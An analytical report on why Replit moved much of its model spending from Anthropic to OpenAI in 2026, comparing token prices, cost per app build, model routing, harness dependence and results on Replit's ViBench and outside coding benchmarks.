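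Replit told Core subscribers they could create up to 30 times more this way, according to Plushcap. That figure is roughly in line with the models' prices. Per input token, Opus 5 cost 25 times as much as Luna that month, and Fable 5 cost 50 times as much. But the comparison assumes that Luna does the job equally well, and "up to" means some customers may gain much less.

### Replit's earlier work with OpenAI

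OpenAI's launch page goes straight from Replit's early use of GPT-3 to Luna and leaves out the years when Claude ran Replit Agent.

The companies had grown closer by 30 July 2026, when OpenAI announced Luna's price cut and quoted Catasta calling the model "the closest we've come to intelligence too cheap to meter". Replit almost certainly knew about the cut in advance, and it had Free Mode ready 20 days later. At the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, provided a statement about the businesses people could start with such tools. Catasta promised more joint launches and told Forlini that Replit was "working more and more closely with OpenAI".

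None of this required Replit to leave Anthropic, but it makes Masad's October remark less abrupt than it looked.

### The price cut that made it affordable

OpenAI cut Luna's price from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. On the launch page, Masad, like Catasta, credited the cut with making Free Mode possible.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to running its models more efficiently. The models took a more direct path through their work, better scheduling kept the hardware busy, and agents repeated less work. OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite some of the low-level code that runs on its chips, which helped lower the cost of serving the model by 20 percent. Sol's experiments made token generation over 15 percent more efficient. Thibault Sottiaux, who heads OpenAI's core products, told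 Forlini that the company had not simply gained more computing power.

Those two figures explain only part of the 80 percent price cut. Even if the gains did not overlap and applied fully to Luna, they would lower the cost of running it by about 30 percent. OpenAI does not quantify the rest. Luna had been generally available for only three weeks when OpenAI cut the price, and the cost of running a model is unlikely to fall by 80 percent in that time. The original price probably left OpenAI plenty of room to lower it.

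OpenAI had a commercial reason to cut prices. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that customers are increasingly interested in price and that cheap Chinese open-weight models are putting pressure on both OpenAI and Anthropic. The reason for the cut matters to Replit mainly because a price set to win customers could rise later. So far, prices have fallen further. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna on 22 September at $0.10 and $0.50, according to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026).

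Sol's price also fell, although OpenAI had left it out of the July cut. On 21 August, two days after the Free Mode launch, OpenAI lowered GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 to $4 for input and from $30 to $20 for output, as a promotion. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the old and new rates. GPT-6 Sol, released on the same day as GPT-6 Luna, cost $2 for input and $10 for output. In under two months, the list price of OpenAI's Sol models had fallen by 60 percent for input and by two-thirds for output. The price of Anthropic's Opus fell by only 20 percent over roughly the same period.

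### Token prices in October 2026

The table below gives list prices in dollars per million tokens, from OpenAI's price list in late September and Anthropic's *Pricing* in early October. The price for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind Free Mode at its launch, is from July. Cached input is text that the lab has recently processed and stored, so the lab charges much less to read it again.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
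|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $0.25 | $50.00 |

The labs' best models, Astra and Fable 5.1, cost the same except for cached input, for which Fable cost a quarter as much. Sol cost half as much as Opus 5.5, but Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 matched Sol's price in all three columns. OpenAI was far cheaper only for small models. Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model in early October, cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, ten times as much as GPT-6 Luna.

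The list prices fully support Masad's cost argument for the everyday work in Free Mode, but for harder work they support it only if Sol can do jobs that would otherwise need Opus or Fable.

### What one build would cost

Suppose Replit Agent builds Velocity's site in 100 requests to a model. Each request contains an average of 50,000 tokens, most of them resent from earlier steps, for a total of 5 million input tokens. The model writes 1,000 tokens per request, or 100,000 in total. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from Replit.

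The bill is the number of tokens of each kind multiplied by its price. If 90 percent of the input is cached, Opus 5.5 costs

0.5 × $4 + 4.5 × $0.20 + 0.1 × $20 = $4.90

with the tokens counted in millions. The same build on each model comes to:

| Model | Without caching | With 90% of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.55 | $0.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.12 | $0.31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $11.00 | $2.90 |
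| Claude Opus 5.5 | $22.00 | $4.90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $55.00 | $14.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $55.00 | $11.13 |

The table leaves out the 25 percent surcharge that both labs apply to text the first time they store it. The surcharge would add at most $1.25 to any of these bills.

Caching cuts every bill by more than two-thirds. With caching, Fable 5.1 costs 23 percent less than Astra, although their headline prices are the same, and the gap between Sol and Opus 5.5 narrows. An agent resends so much text that the price of cached input, which most comparisons leave out, can matter more than the price of new input.

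Anthropic also had a pricing advantage on very long requests. OpenAI charged a higher rate for long context, which raised Astra's input price from $10 to $20 and its output price from $50 to $75. Anthropic charged its normal rate for requests of up to a million tokens. The difference wouldn't affect the example, where requests are short, but it could affect a customer who has spent a year adding to a large app.

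The table assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, which is unlikely because models split text into tokens differently. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.7 and later models may use up to 35 percent more tokens than its older models for the same text. Opus 4.7 had the same list price per token as Opus 4.6, so some of Replit's work may have become considerably more expensive when it adopted Opus 4.7 in April. If Fable 5.1 used 35 percent more tokens than Astra, its cached build would cost $15.02, and Astra would be slightly cheaper.

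Models also differ in how much they write, how many steps they take and how often they try an approach that fails. OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. This is OpenAI's claim about its own product, but if Astra needed a quarter fewer tokens than Fable to build the same site, it would again be cheaper.

Failed builds can change the models' cost ranking more than any of these factors. If each attempt costs the same and has the same chance of success, the average cost of a working site is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. Suppose Sol succeeds half the time and Opus 5.5 succeeds nine times in ten. A working site then costs an average of $5.80 with Sol and $5.44 with Opus, even though Opus costs twice as much per token. Replit's benchmark, ViBench, allows a comparison of cost per finished build.

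By the same calculation, GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.31 an attempt, would produce a working site for an average of $3.10 in tokens even if it failed nine times out of ten. But Velocity's owner would have to sit through ten attempts on average, and check each one, before she had a site she could use, and she would probably leave Replit first. Luna makes sense for small changes that it nearly always gets right, which is roughly how Replit uses it.

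### Why cost weighs on Replit

Replit collects a fixed monthly fee, but its model costs depend on what each customer does. The whole $20 Core fee would buy about 64 of the cached builds in the example with GPT-5.6 Luna at the July price, compared with about 13 before the cut. It would buy four with Opus 5.5 and one with Fable 5.1. In practice, the fee covers fewer builds, because Replit also has to pay for staff and servers, and the fee includes monthly credits that customers can spend on paid modes and hosting.

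Credits protect Replit from the cost of heavy use better than a flat allowance does. In a paid mode, Velocity's owner spends more credits on a bigger job, which Replit describes as charging customers for what they build and how much they use its tools. Replit can set the price of a credit above what the tokens cost. In Free Mode, it earns nothing extra from a customer who uses the full allowance every five hours, so it relies on usage limits, lighter users and Luna staying cheap. It presumably also hopes that people who start a project for free will pay for the difficult parts.

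Replit has also given customers more for their money in other ways. In February 2026 it cut Core from $25 to $20 a month and let up to five people collaborate on that plan. It also introduced Pro, which starts at $100 a month, allows up to 15 builders and offers discounts on larger bundles of credits, according to Plushcap's *Replit Goes "Pro" with More Discounts & More Collaborators*. In August it promised that the renamed Power mode would cost the same as Economy and perform at least as well. Unless Replit also reduced what customers get for their credits, each of these changes leaves less of its income to pay for tokens.

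Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, which for Replit include model tokens and servers. The reported OpenAI contract alone is worth at least a tenth of the annual recurring revenue that Replit hopes to reach by the end of 2026. A 30 percent change in a bill of that size could determine whether Replit makes a profit.

Model prices matter even more on long jobs. If a customer gave the agents $3,000 for a project, as Replit did for its monitoring system, and they spent it all on tokens, a 30 percent discount would save $900.

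### Undisclosed discounts

A customer as large as Replit is unlikely to pay list price. Anthropic states in its price list that volume discounts "are negotiated on a case-by-case basis". If OpenAI's reported discount means 30 percent off every price in the table, Astra's cached build falls from $14.50 to $10.15, less than Fable 5.1's at list price. Anthropic could match that with a 9 percent discount, and a 30 percent discount would lower Fable's price to $7.79. Replit's actual discount from Anthropic is not public, so for the top models the private terms could decide which lab was cheaper.

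Buying Claude through Google would not have been cheaper at list prices. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists the same rates for Fable 5.1 on Google's Vertex AI as on Anthropic's own API, or 10 percent more if the model must run in a particular region. Google may have offered Replit separate terms, since Replit also rents servers from it.

List prices also kept changing after the talk. By late November, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same two prices for that model. OpenAI had also cut its charge for cached input to $0.40, compared with Anthropic's $0.20. That reduces Fable's lead on the example build from 23 percent to about 9 percent.

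Discounts matter much less if Sol can replace Fable. At list prices, a cached build costs $2.90 with Sol and $11.13 with Fable, so Anthropic would need to discount Fable by 74 percent to match Sol. If Masad is right that Sol is ahead of the competition at building apps, OpenAI was much cheaper for Replit's main product even before any discount. If Sol is only as good as Sonnet 5.5, which had the same list price, the saving came almost entirely from the deal Masad negotiated.

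## How Replit divides work among models and adapts to a new one

Whether Sol can replace Fable depends on the job. Replit's Intelligent Model Routing, released on 26 August 2026, picks a model for each job based on quality, speed and cost. It lets Replit move most of its work from one lab to another without removing any lab's models. Tests from autumn 2026 suggest that such a move is technically fairly easy, at least between top models.

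*Fable & The End of the Free Lunch* (Breunig, 2026) traces developers' interest in dividing work among models to Fable's price. Before Fable, developers could send everything to the newest model, because each one was better than the last and cost no more. Fable was much better but so expensive that cheaper models made more sense for most code. Breunig now works out a design with Fable, then has GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that costs about a ninth as much, write the code. Catasta similarly told Fortune when Free Mode launched that "a lot of tasks don't require the frontier-level intelligence."

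### How routing works

According to Replit's *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026), work starts in Free Mode, where Replit picks the model and Replit Agent asks before using a paid mode. The owner of Velocity, the car-rental business, can decline. If she pays for one harder request, her project returns to Free Mode afterwards, so she won't keep spending credits by accident.

She can also choose one of the paid modes, Power or Max, and leave the model set to Auto. Replit then routes each part of the work to a model based on its difficulty. Auto also sets the effort level, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Routing can therefore save money by choosing a cheaper model or by having the same model reason less.

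If she would rather choose for herself, she can pick a model and an effort level. Replit recommends a level for each model and warns that higher ones can be slower and more expensive. (Confusingly, Max is the name of both a mode and the highest effort level.)

In a large company, an administrator sets a list of approved models for each workspace, and Replit routes only among those. Replit had announced controls over models across workspaces on 21 August, five days before routing. Some companies have reasons besides price to limit which models they use. Breunig reports that Fable's access controls and data retention requirements made companies think harder about where they sent their data. A company worried about this could leave Fable off its list, and one that trusts only Anthropic could presumably approve only Claude.

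A router that changes models too often partway through a job could lose much of what it saves, because the discount for cached input applies only to text that the same model has recently read. A new model has to read the project at full price. If Velocity's project has built up 50,000 tokens of context, handing it to Fable 5.1 costs $0.50 before the model writes anything. If Fable had been doing the work all along, rereading the same text would cost about a cent, at its cached rate of $0.25 per million tokens.

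Replit chooses models based on its own tests of how they perform on real tasks. It hasn't published how it weighs quality against cost or what share of the work goes to each lab's models.

### The claim of 65 percent lower cost

Replit says that in its testing, routing matched the output quality of "the previous version of Max Mode" at 65 percent lower cost. It doesn't say how many tasks it tested, which models it used or how it judged quality. It's also unclear whether "cost" means what Replit pays the labs or what customers pay in credits.

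The baseline is also unclear, because Max had existed under that name for only a week. The "previous version" could be the old Power mode or Max as it ran that week. If that version used an expensive model at high effort for every step, a large saving would have been easy to achieve.

Token prices give some idea of what the claim requires. Suppose the old mode did everything with Fable 5, at $10 per million input tokens. Moving all of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, at $4, would save only 60 percent. Luna cost $0.20, so each token moved from Fable to Luna saves 98 percent, and Replit would have to move

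0.65 ÷ 0.98 = 66 percent

of the tokens to save 65 percent overall. If the old mode used Opus 5, at $5, the answer is 68 percent. Either way, the router would have had to send about two-thirds of the work in Replit's most demanding mode to a small model without making the apps worse.

It may not have needed to go that far, because running a model at lower effort also costs less, and much of an agent's work is simple, such as finding a file or changing a label. The claim is plausible, but nobody outside Replit can check it.

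### How much a model depends on its harness

Routing works only if Replit's harness suits every model it might choose, but in 2025 Replit had tuned its instructions closely to one Claude model. Replit's engineers wrote about harness design again on 29 September 2026, in *Free the models: Harness design at the frontier*. This is probably the September post that البديل cites as evidence that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were still in production. If so, Replit was still using Anthropic's best models to serve customers about two weeks before Masad spoke.

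Outside tests give some idea of how closely a harness has to fit its model. In Jain's experiment, *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, GPT-6 Sol did equally well with and without a harness. The agents' task was to build a web service that searched for products and passed requests to an ordering system. An attempt succeeded only if the service started and passed all 178 tests, which were hidden from the agents.

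With the harness, Sol used about 11.3 million tokens per run instead of 1.1 million, and took 20 minutes instead of 7. Jain also tried Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash without the harness, and each succeeded on its first try. These were only exploratory runs, but they show that models from three labs could do the same job from the same written brief.

GPT-6 Luna was the cheaper model that needed the harness to succeed every time, but when it failed without the harness, it came close to passing. According to *Harnesses pay where models vary*, a commentary written by an AI agent, the rejected services still passed at least 144 of the 178 tests. One returned the wrong code when an order timed out and another looked for a password under a slightly wrong name, which are the kind of mistakes a harness is good at catching.

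However, Jain's brief was unusually detailed, and the service was new. Velocity's owner would never specify what should happen when an order times out, so on Replit the harness or the model has to supply that detail. Sol might do worse with one vague sentence than it did with Jain's brief.

Ramp's comparison of native and generic harnesses covered more models and tested them on fixing existing software. Its generic harness, which offered little more than a command line, is a rough stand-in for a company that changes labs and does no tuning at all. micjm lists the three largest and three smallest losses among 13 models, with each model's score on an index of general ability:

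| Model | Index | Native harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |

Stronger models tended to lose less, but ability accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in losses (R² = 0.304), and the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Muse Wonder and Terra have almost the same index score, yet Terra lost nearly ten points and Muse Wonder less than one. Replit therefore can't tell from a model's general ability how well it will do in Replit's harness and has to test each one.

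The harness also changed which model scored higher. Terra beat Opus 5.5 by 2.6 points when each ran in its native harness, but Opus won by 10.6 points in the generic one. Masad's claim that OpenAI's models are better at building apps may therefore be true in Replit's harness but not in someone else's.

In two other tests, the harness affected cost more than success. The Belgian research center imec ran two open models in OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Pi, a bare open-source harness. Every combination solved between 28 and 33 of 64 tasks. Neither model is a top model, so this is some evidence against the idea that weaker models need a harness fitted to them. *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley's Sky Lab tested 21 pairings of model and harness. Fable 5 passed about 97 percent of tasks in Claude Code, Codex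 and Pi alike, but cost twice as much in Anthropic's own Claude Code as in Pi.

The security company Endor Labs provides the best evidence on the other side. The investor Tunguz reports its finding that GPT-5.5 wrote working code 61.5 percent of the time in Codex and 87.2 percent in the harness of Cursor, a coding company. Tunguz concludes that harnesses affect performance more than models do, but Opus 4.7 improved much less, from 87.2 percent in Claude Code to 91.1 percent in Cursor.

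The two models were 25.7 points apart in their makers' harnesses but only 3.9 points apart in Cursor's. If a company like Replit has a good harness of its own, it may find the labs' models more interchangeable than they appear in the labs' own products, and so may not be locked in to one lab.

### What it takes to change suppliers

Moving to OpenAI reportedly took Replit a few hours of code changes and a few days of work on its products. That is believable because the harness tests found that a strong model does nearly as well in an unfamiliar harness. Replit was also already running models from both labs, so it had built the connections and learned how each lab's models behave.

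That preparation takes work, as Cleary describes in *Harness as a Service*. Cleary's team built a product called Converge on a framework that supported many labs' models, and wrote a lot of custom code for tools and a separate set of instructions for each lab. It then released the product with only Anthropic's models, because no others passed its internal tests. Cleary would now choose Anthropic's own toolkit from the start and get its improvements without having to build them.

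This argument works for a small team that will use one lab anyway, but Replit uses several, and it spends enough on models for a 30 percent discount to pay for a lot of engineering. Masad seems to have reached that view before the move. In *Why the SaaS Apocalypse is Justified & Why Coding Models are Plateauing*, Podcast Digest's paraphrase of an interview with him, he argues that a company must change its model strategy every three to six months and that being locked in costs more than switching.

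Working with many models might even improve a harness. Factory's *Droid 1.0* (2026) argues that engineers who tune for a single model can't easily tell real progress from adjustments to that model's quirks. Factory has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a router and a harness for many models, but the Endor Labs results fit the argument.

Adapting to a new model may partly involve deleting old rules from the harness. *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) tested Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in a harness with a fixed workflow and a 20-second limit on commands, and in a minimal one that let the model set its own limits. Both harnesses passed every ordinary task, but the minimal one cost 13 to 17 percent less. On a build that took 35 seconds, the fixed harness passed once in four tries and the minimal one passed every time. The test was small, with two runs of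 each task, and Alfred and Bob designed the slow build to expose the time limit. But a harness as old as Replit's could easily contain rules that helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and now hinder newer models.

Lock-in is more likely to come from features that only one lab sells. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent with a better harness. According to rickhigh, the two changes behind the gain are settings in OpenAI's paid API and aren't part of the harness code it gives away. Replit would have to rebuild any such settings it relied on, or do without them, if it left OpenAI.

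Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model, may be the hardest for Replit to replace. Its price makes Free Mode affordable, and it depended heavily on its harness in both Jain's and Ramp's tests. A replacement would need to be about as cheap, and Replit would probably have to tune its harness again to make the new model reliable. Replacing Astra with Fable would be simpler, since the two cost about the same and Fable 5.2 barely needed its native harness in Ramp's test.

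### Changing the default without removing a model

The word "switch" is ambiguous because Replit routes work among models. If Replit changed which lab's models Auto prefers, Velocity's owner might find GPT-6 Astra doing work that Fable had done the week before, even though she had changed nothing. Customers who had picked Claude by hand and companies that had approved only Claude models would keep getting Claude. Anthropic could lose most of Replit's spending this way while every Claude model remained available.

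This is probably close to what happened in October. Replit Agent was still using Claude afterwards. Pingoru's *Anthropic Models Facing Issues* (2026), a second copy of Replit's notice about the fault on 2 December, names Replit Agent as the affected component, so the fault reached the main product. It may also have affected the service that supplies Claude to customers' own apps. Pingoru lists the incident as minor, as one would expect if Claude now does a small part of the work, though this could also mean that few requests failed.

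Replit could move the default back to Anthropic in the same way, and Masad's timetable of three to six months suggests he expects to keep reconsidering the choice.

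## ViBench, the test Replit uses to choose models

Replit changes models every few months and uses its own benchmark, ViBench, to help decide which one suits its customers best. The first version tests whether a model can build a web app from a written specification. ViBench 2.0, released on 3 November 2026, tests whether a model can keep adding to a product without breaking it.

In October, Masad said OpenAI's Sol and Astra were ahead on benchmarks for building apps from scratch. ViBench's published scores don't show whether he was right. In outside tests from the same months, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored close together, and which company led depended on the task.

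### The first ViBench

*ViBench*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, introduced the first version of the test. Of its 20 authors, 12 work at Replit and seven at the AI lab of Georgian, an investment firm with a stake in Replit. Only Heather Miller of Carnegie Mellon University belongs to neither.

*Partial Routing* (Arya and Jain, 2026) explains how a run works. (This is Kshitij Jain of Georgian, not the Naresh Jain who tested harnesses.) An agent starts with an empty computer and a document, drawn from real use of Replit, that describes what the app should do. When the agent finishes, a second agent opens the app in a browser and follows a set of test plans, clicking and typing as a user would. The app's score is its average over the plans, from 0 to 100, so an app that half works earns about half the points.

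Anthropic had a slight lead on ViBench in May 2026. According to Georgian's *Why Georgian and Replit Created a Benchmark on Vibe Coding*, Opus 4.8 passed 87.8 percent of the tasks across 24 apps and GPT-5.5 passed 86.5 percent. With so few apps, the 1.3-point gap could easily be chance. Replit was running ViBench about ten times a week to check performance and cost before any change to its product.

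Scores have risen since then. Arya and Jain had GPT-6.1 Sol lead the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna on ten apps, and the pair scored 88.2, compared with about 93.4 for Sol alone and 73.6 for Luna alone. Sol's score left little room for higher scores on the test, which is one reason to build a harder one. It doesn't show that Sol had overtaken Claude, because the May scores come from older models and a different set of apps.

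### How version 2.0 grades a product

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes 17 web products that resemble widely used software, each with its own interface, server and database. The products grow through a total of 241 feature requests, about 14 each. A browser agent then runs 544 test plans, an average of 32 per product, and a build passes only if all its plans pass.

If Velocity, the car-rental business, were one of the 17 products, the first request might be for a page where customers can see available cars and reserve one. The next might be to add deposits, and later ones to add seasonal prices, cancellations and a calendar for staff. Because the agent keeps building on code it wrote earlier, a careless choice at the start, such as storing each reservation as a single date instead of a start and an end, can cause trouble ten requests later.

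Grading begins only after the last request. In one plan, the browser agent might reserve a car for a weekend as one customer, then log in as another and try to book the same car for that Saturday. If the site accepts both bookings, the whole build fails, even if the other 31 plans pass.

*EvoWeb* (2026), a separate benchmark of growing web apps, includes an example of such a request. On a site where someone collects links for their followers, the user asks: "Pin Merch Store for me so it sits above Newsletter in Offers." Five browser tests check the result. Three cover the feature itself, including whether an unpinned link returns to its old position rather than the bottom of the list. One checks that the change also appears in the site's preview. The last checks that a scheduled link the agent added for an earlier request still appears when it should.

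Long projects differ most from single tasks on that last kind of test, because a model can do everything in the latest request correctly and still break something the customer already relied on.

### Why 98 percent of tests can mean 65 percent of products

Catasta tested nine models. The three strongest passed up to 98 percent of test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65 percent of builds. No open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) delivered a working product.

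The gap comes mostly from multiplication. If each of 32 plans has a 98 percent chance of passing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all of them pass is

0.98³² = 0.52

or 52 percent. The same calculation for other pass rates gives:

| Plans passed | Products with all 32 plans passed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

The best models did better than 52 percent, probably because failures cluster. One bug in the login page can break several plans in the same build without affecting other builds. At a 98 percent pass rate, a build fails 0.64 plans on average. If all the failures are in 35 percent of builds, each of those builds fails about 1.8 plans. These estimates are rough because products have different numbers of plans and the 98 and 65 percent figures may come from different models.

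A broken product is therefore usually close to working. Velocity's owner could fix many of the faults with one more request, if she notices them. She would soon notice a button that doesn't work, but she might not find out about double bookings until two customers turn up for the same car.

The strict score also magnifies small differences between strong models. Catasta reports that pass@1, the share of builds that succeed on a single attempt, rose from 3 to 53 percent on the public products over three releases of one model family. By the calculation above, a model could make that jump by passing 98 percent of plans instead of 90, which would have raised its score on the first ViBench by eight points.

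### What a finished product costs

The cost per build in that family also fell by more than half. If Replit starts again after each failure, a finished product takes an average of 33 builds at a pass rate of 3 percent and 1.9 builds at 53 percent. The cost of a finished product therefore fell at least 35-fold, mostly because of the higher pass rate.

This matters for Replit's routing because making each build cheaper can make each finished product more expensive. When Sol led Luna in Arya and Jain's test, the pair cost 37 percent as much as Sol alone and scored about five points less. If those scores were pass rates on a product with 32 independent plans, Sol alone would finish it 11 percent of the time and the pair 1.8 percent, so each finished product would cost 2.3 times as much with the pair. Real failures cluster, so the true penalty would probably be smaller, but Replit could not see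 it from an average score.

### Which models lead on ViBench 2.0

In the paper's abstract, Catasta gives the results without naming any of the nine models, so those figures can't show whether OpenAI's lead Anthropic's.

The improving family may be OpenAI's Sol, which had three versions out by the end of October (GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1). The fall in Sol's list price since July would by itself have cut the cost of a build by more than half. The price of Anthropic's Opus fell far less, so an Opus model would have needed to work much more efficiently to match that saving. This is only a guess, but if it is right, Sol improved greatly in the months before Replit moved its spending, and Masad had a good reason to change his mind about OpenAI.

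Even with the names, a small lead could easily be due to chance. The reported 3 and 53 percent match 1 and 17 successes in 32 builds, so Replit may have built each of the eight public products four times. If it did the same for all 17 products, making 68 builds, a score of 65 percent would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and two models would have to differ by about 16 points before chance became unlikely to explain the gap. The true uncertainty is larger, because four builds of the same product tend to succeed or fail together.

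### Which test Masad could have meant

Masad cited public and private benchmarks, and the first ViBench is the best match for the public ones. Its leaderboard was already online, and its from-scratch test, which Georgian calls Zero-to-One, measures exactly what Masad was discussing. He may also have meant other companies' public tests.

The private part could be Replit's own runs of either version. Replit almost certainly had some of the ViBench 2.0 results when Masad spoke, 19 days before that version came out. But version 2.0 mostly measures what happens after the first request, which his claim about building from scratch didn't cover.

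The most direct evidence on Masad's claim is probably a set of internal scores that Replit has not published, and those scores may well have favored OpenAI. Replit had both labs' latest models and ran its test several times a week, so Masad had better information about Replit's product than any outsider did.

### How far to trust ViBench

Replit has a strong interest in an accurate test. If ViBench ranked models wrongly, Replit would pay for models that build worse apps, and it would lose customers. It has less reason to be even-handed about what it publishes, because a good result for one lab helps in price negotiations with another. Catasta is an author of both papers and spoke for Replit at the August launch with OpenAI.

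But he did not create ViBench to promote OpenAI, since he presented it at an Anthropic event in May. Claude narrowly led the leaderboard at the time, and Replit was still buying mostly from Anthropic. The published scores could reflect either changes in the models or changes in Replit's business relationship.

Grader errors are also a concern, because under the all-or-nothing rule one wrongly failed plan fails the whole product. If the browser agent wrongly failed 1 percent of working plans, a perfect product with 32 plans would pass only 72 percent of the time, and a measured score of 65 percent could mean that about 90 percent of the products worked. Catasta reports that Replit validated the grading protocol to keep the strict score reliable.

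Validating Replit's grader is essential because AI graders can disagree widely. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), an outside benchmark that also uses a browser agent, found that agreement between pairs of graders ranged from 31.8 to 93.6 percent. If Replit's grader were at the low end, ViBench 2.0 would be too unreliable to use. Even at the high end, some mistakes could still distort the strict score.

Replit has released eight of the 17 products along with the harness and grader, so outsiders can check the grading and run new models themselves. It keeps the other nine private, which stops labs from training their models on the answers. A model that did much better on the public products than on the private ones would be suspected of having trained on the public ones. The drawback is that only Replit can produce a full score.

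The choice of harness could also favor some models. The first ViBench comes with OpenHands, an open-source harness that belongs to neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. That is fairer than using either lab's own harness, but Replit's customers use a different one. Instructions also affect scores. Arya and Jain had one pair of Chinese models build the same apps with different advice about how much work the stronger model should give the weaker one. The pair's score ranged from 65.4 to 78.5, a spread ten times as large as the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in May.

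### Outside tests from the same months

Several companies tested both labs' models between August and December 2026, on three broad kinds of work.

Two of them tested models on building from scratch, which is necessary to test Masad's claim. In August, Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI labs, had models build whole products (Mercor, 2026). The testing firm Vals AI runs *Vibe Code Bench* and keeps its leaderboard up to date.

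Others tested changes to existing software. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, used 21 small tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, in one web app. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used ten tasks from private company code. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, tests whether a change is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept.

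Snorkel AI, another data company, tests code that an agent has to extend again and again, which is closest to ViBench 2.0.

| Test | Work | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, August | New products | Opus 4.8, 65% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 74% |
| Vals AI, by December | New apps | Fable 5.2, 83.5% (1st) | GPT-6.2 Sol (4th) |
| Kryukov and Petrov, August | Small changes to one app | Opus 5, 92% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 84% |
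| Specific Labs, September | Changes to company code | Fable 5.1, 38.8% | GPT-6 Astra, 33.8% |
| Cognition, October | Changes to existing projects | Opus 5.5, 45.5% | GPT-6 Astra, 42.8% |
| Snorkel AI, late 2026 | Repeated extension, strictest score | Opus 5.5, 14.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 16.3% |

Mercor's result on new apps is the best outside support for Masad. GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.8 there, with 73 percent. But Anthropic was already selling a stronger model, Opus 5, which Kryukov and Petrov were testing that same week. Mercor found that even good models built apps that double-booked time slots or sold more stock than existed, and these failures would matter to Velocity's owner too.

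The Vals AI leaderboard suggests the opposite. Fable 5.2 is followed, in order, by Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, GPT-6.2 Sol, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 and both GPT-6.2 models are newer than the ones Masad was comparing. But Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 were already available when he spoke, and both rank above GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the Astra he praised. Sonnet 5.5 also ranks above GPT-6.2 Sol, and in October it had the same list price as the earlier GPT-6 Sol.

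This is the strongest evidence against his claim, though it is only one test. Its grading is also more lenient than ViBench 2.0's. Vals AI counts a feature as working if the app passes more than 90 percent of the steps in its test, and the final score is the share of features that work. A model that leaves a small fault in every app could therefore score well here and still fail every build on ViBench 2.0.

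**Existing code.** Anthropic leads all three of these tests, but only narrowly in the two that include Astra. In Specific Labs' test, each model tried ten tasks eight times each. Fable 5.1 came first with 31 successes in 80 attempts, and Astra came second with 27. The test had only ten tasks, so a different choice of companies could have reversed the order.

In one of those tasks, a company's invoices are going out without tax, and the agent has to fix them before billing reopens on Monday. Some of the businesses on the company's platform set their own tax rate, others need a rate from an outside tax service, and others collect no tax. Exempt customers must never pay tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent's code has to report that and still send the invoice. Most of the difficulty is in finding out how the existing system works, which an agent building a new app from an empty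 folder never has to do.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 percent in the same test, the lowest of eight models. Specific Labs did not include GPT-6 Sol, the version Masad probably meant. Cognition found that the next version, GPT-6.1 Sol, performed particularly well for its cost.

**Growing code.** The top three models are almost level in Snorkel AI's test, which has 196 checkpoints. Astra leads on the strictest measure, GPT-5.6 Sol on a looser one and Opus 5.5 on the loosest. On the strictest measure, Astra at very high effort beat Opus at medium effort by four checkpoints, but it cost $3.87 per checkpoint, compared with $0.99 for Opus. At medium effort, Astra's lead shrank to one checkpoint and its cost fell to $1.33 per checkpoint.

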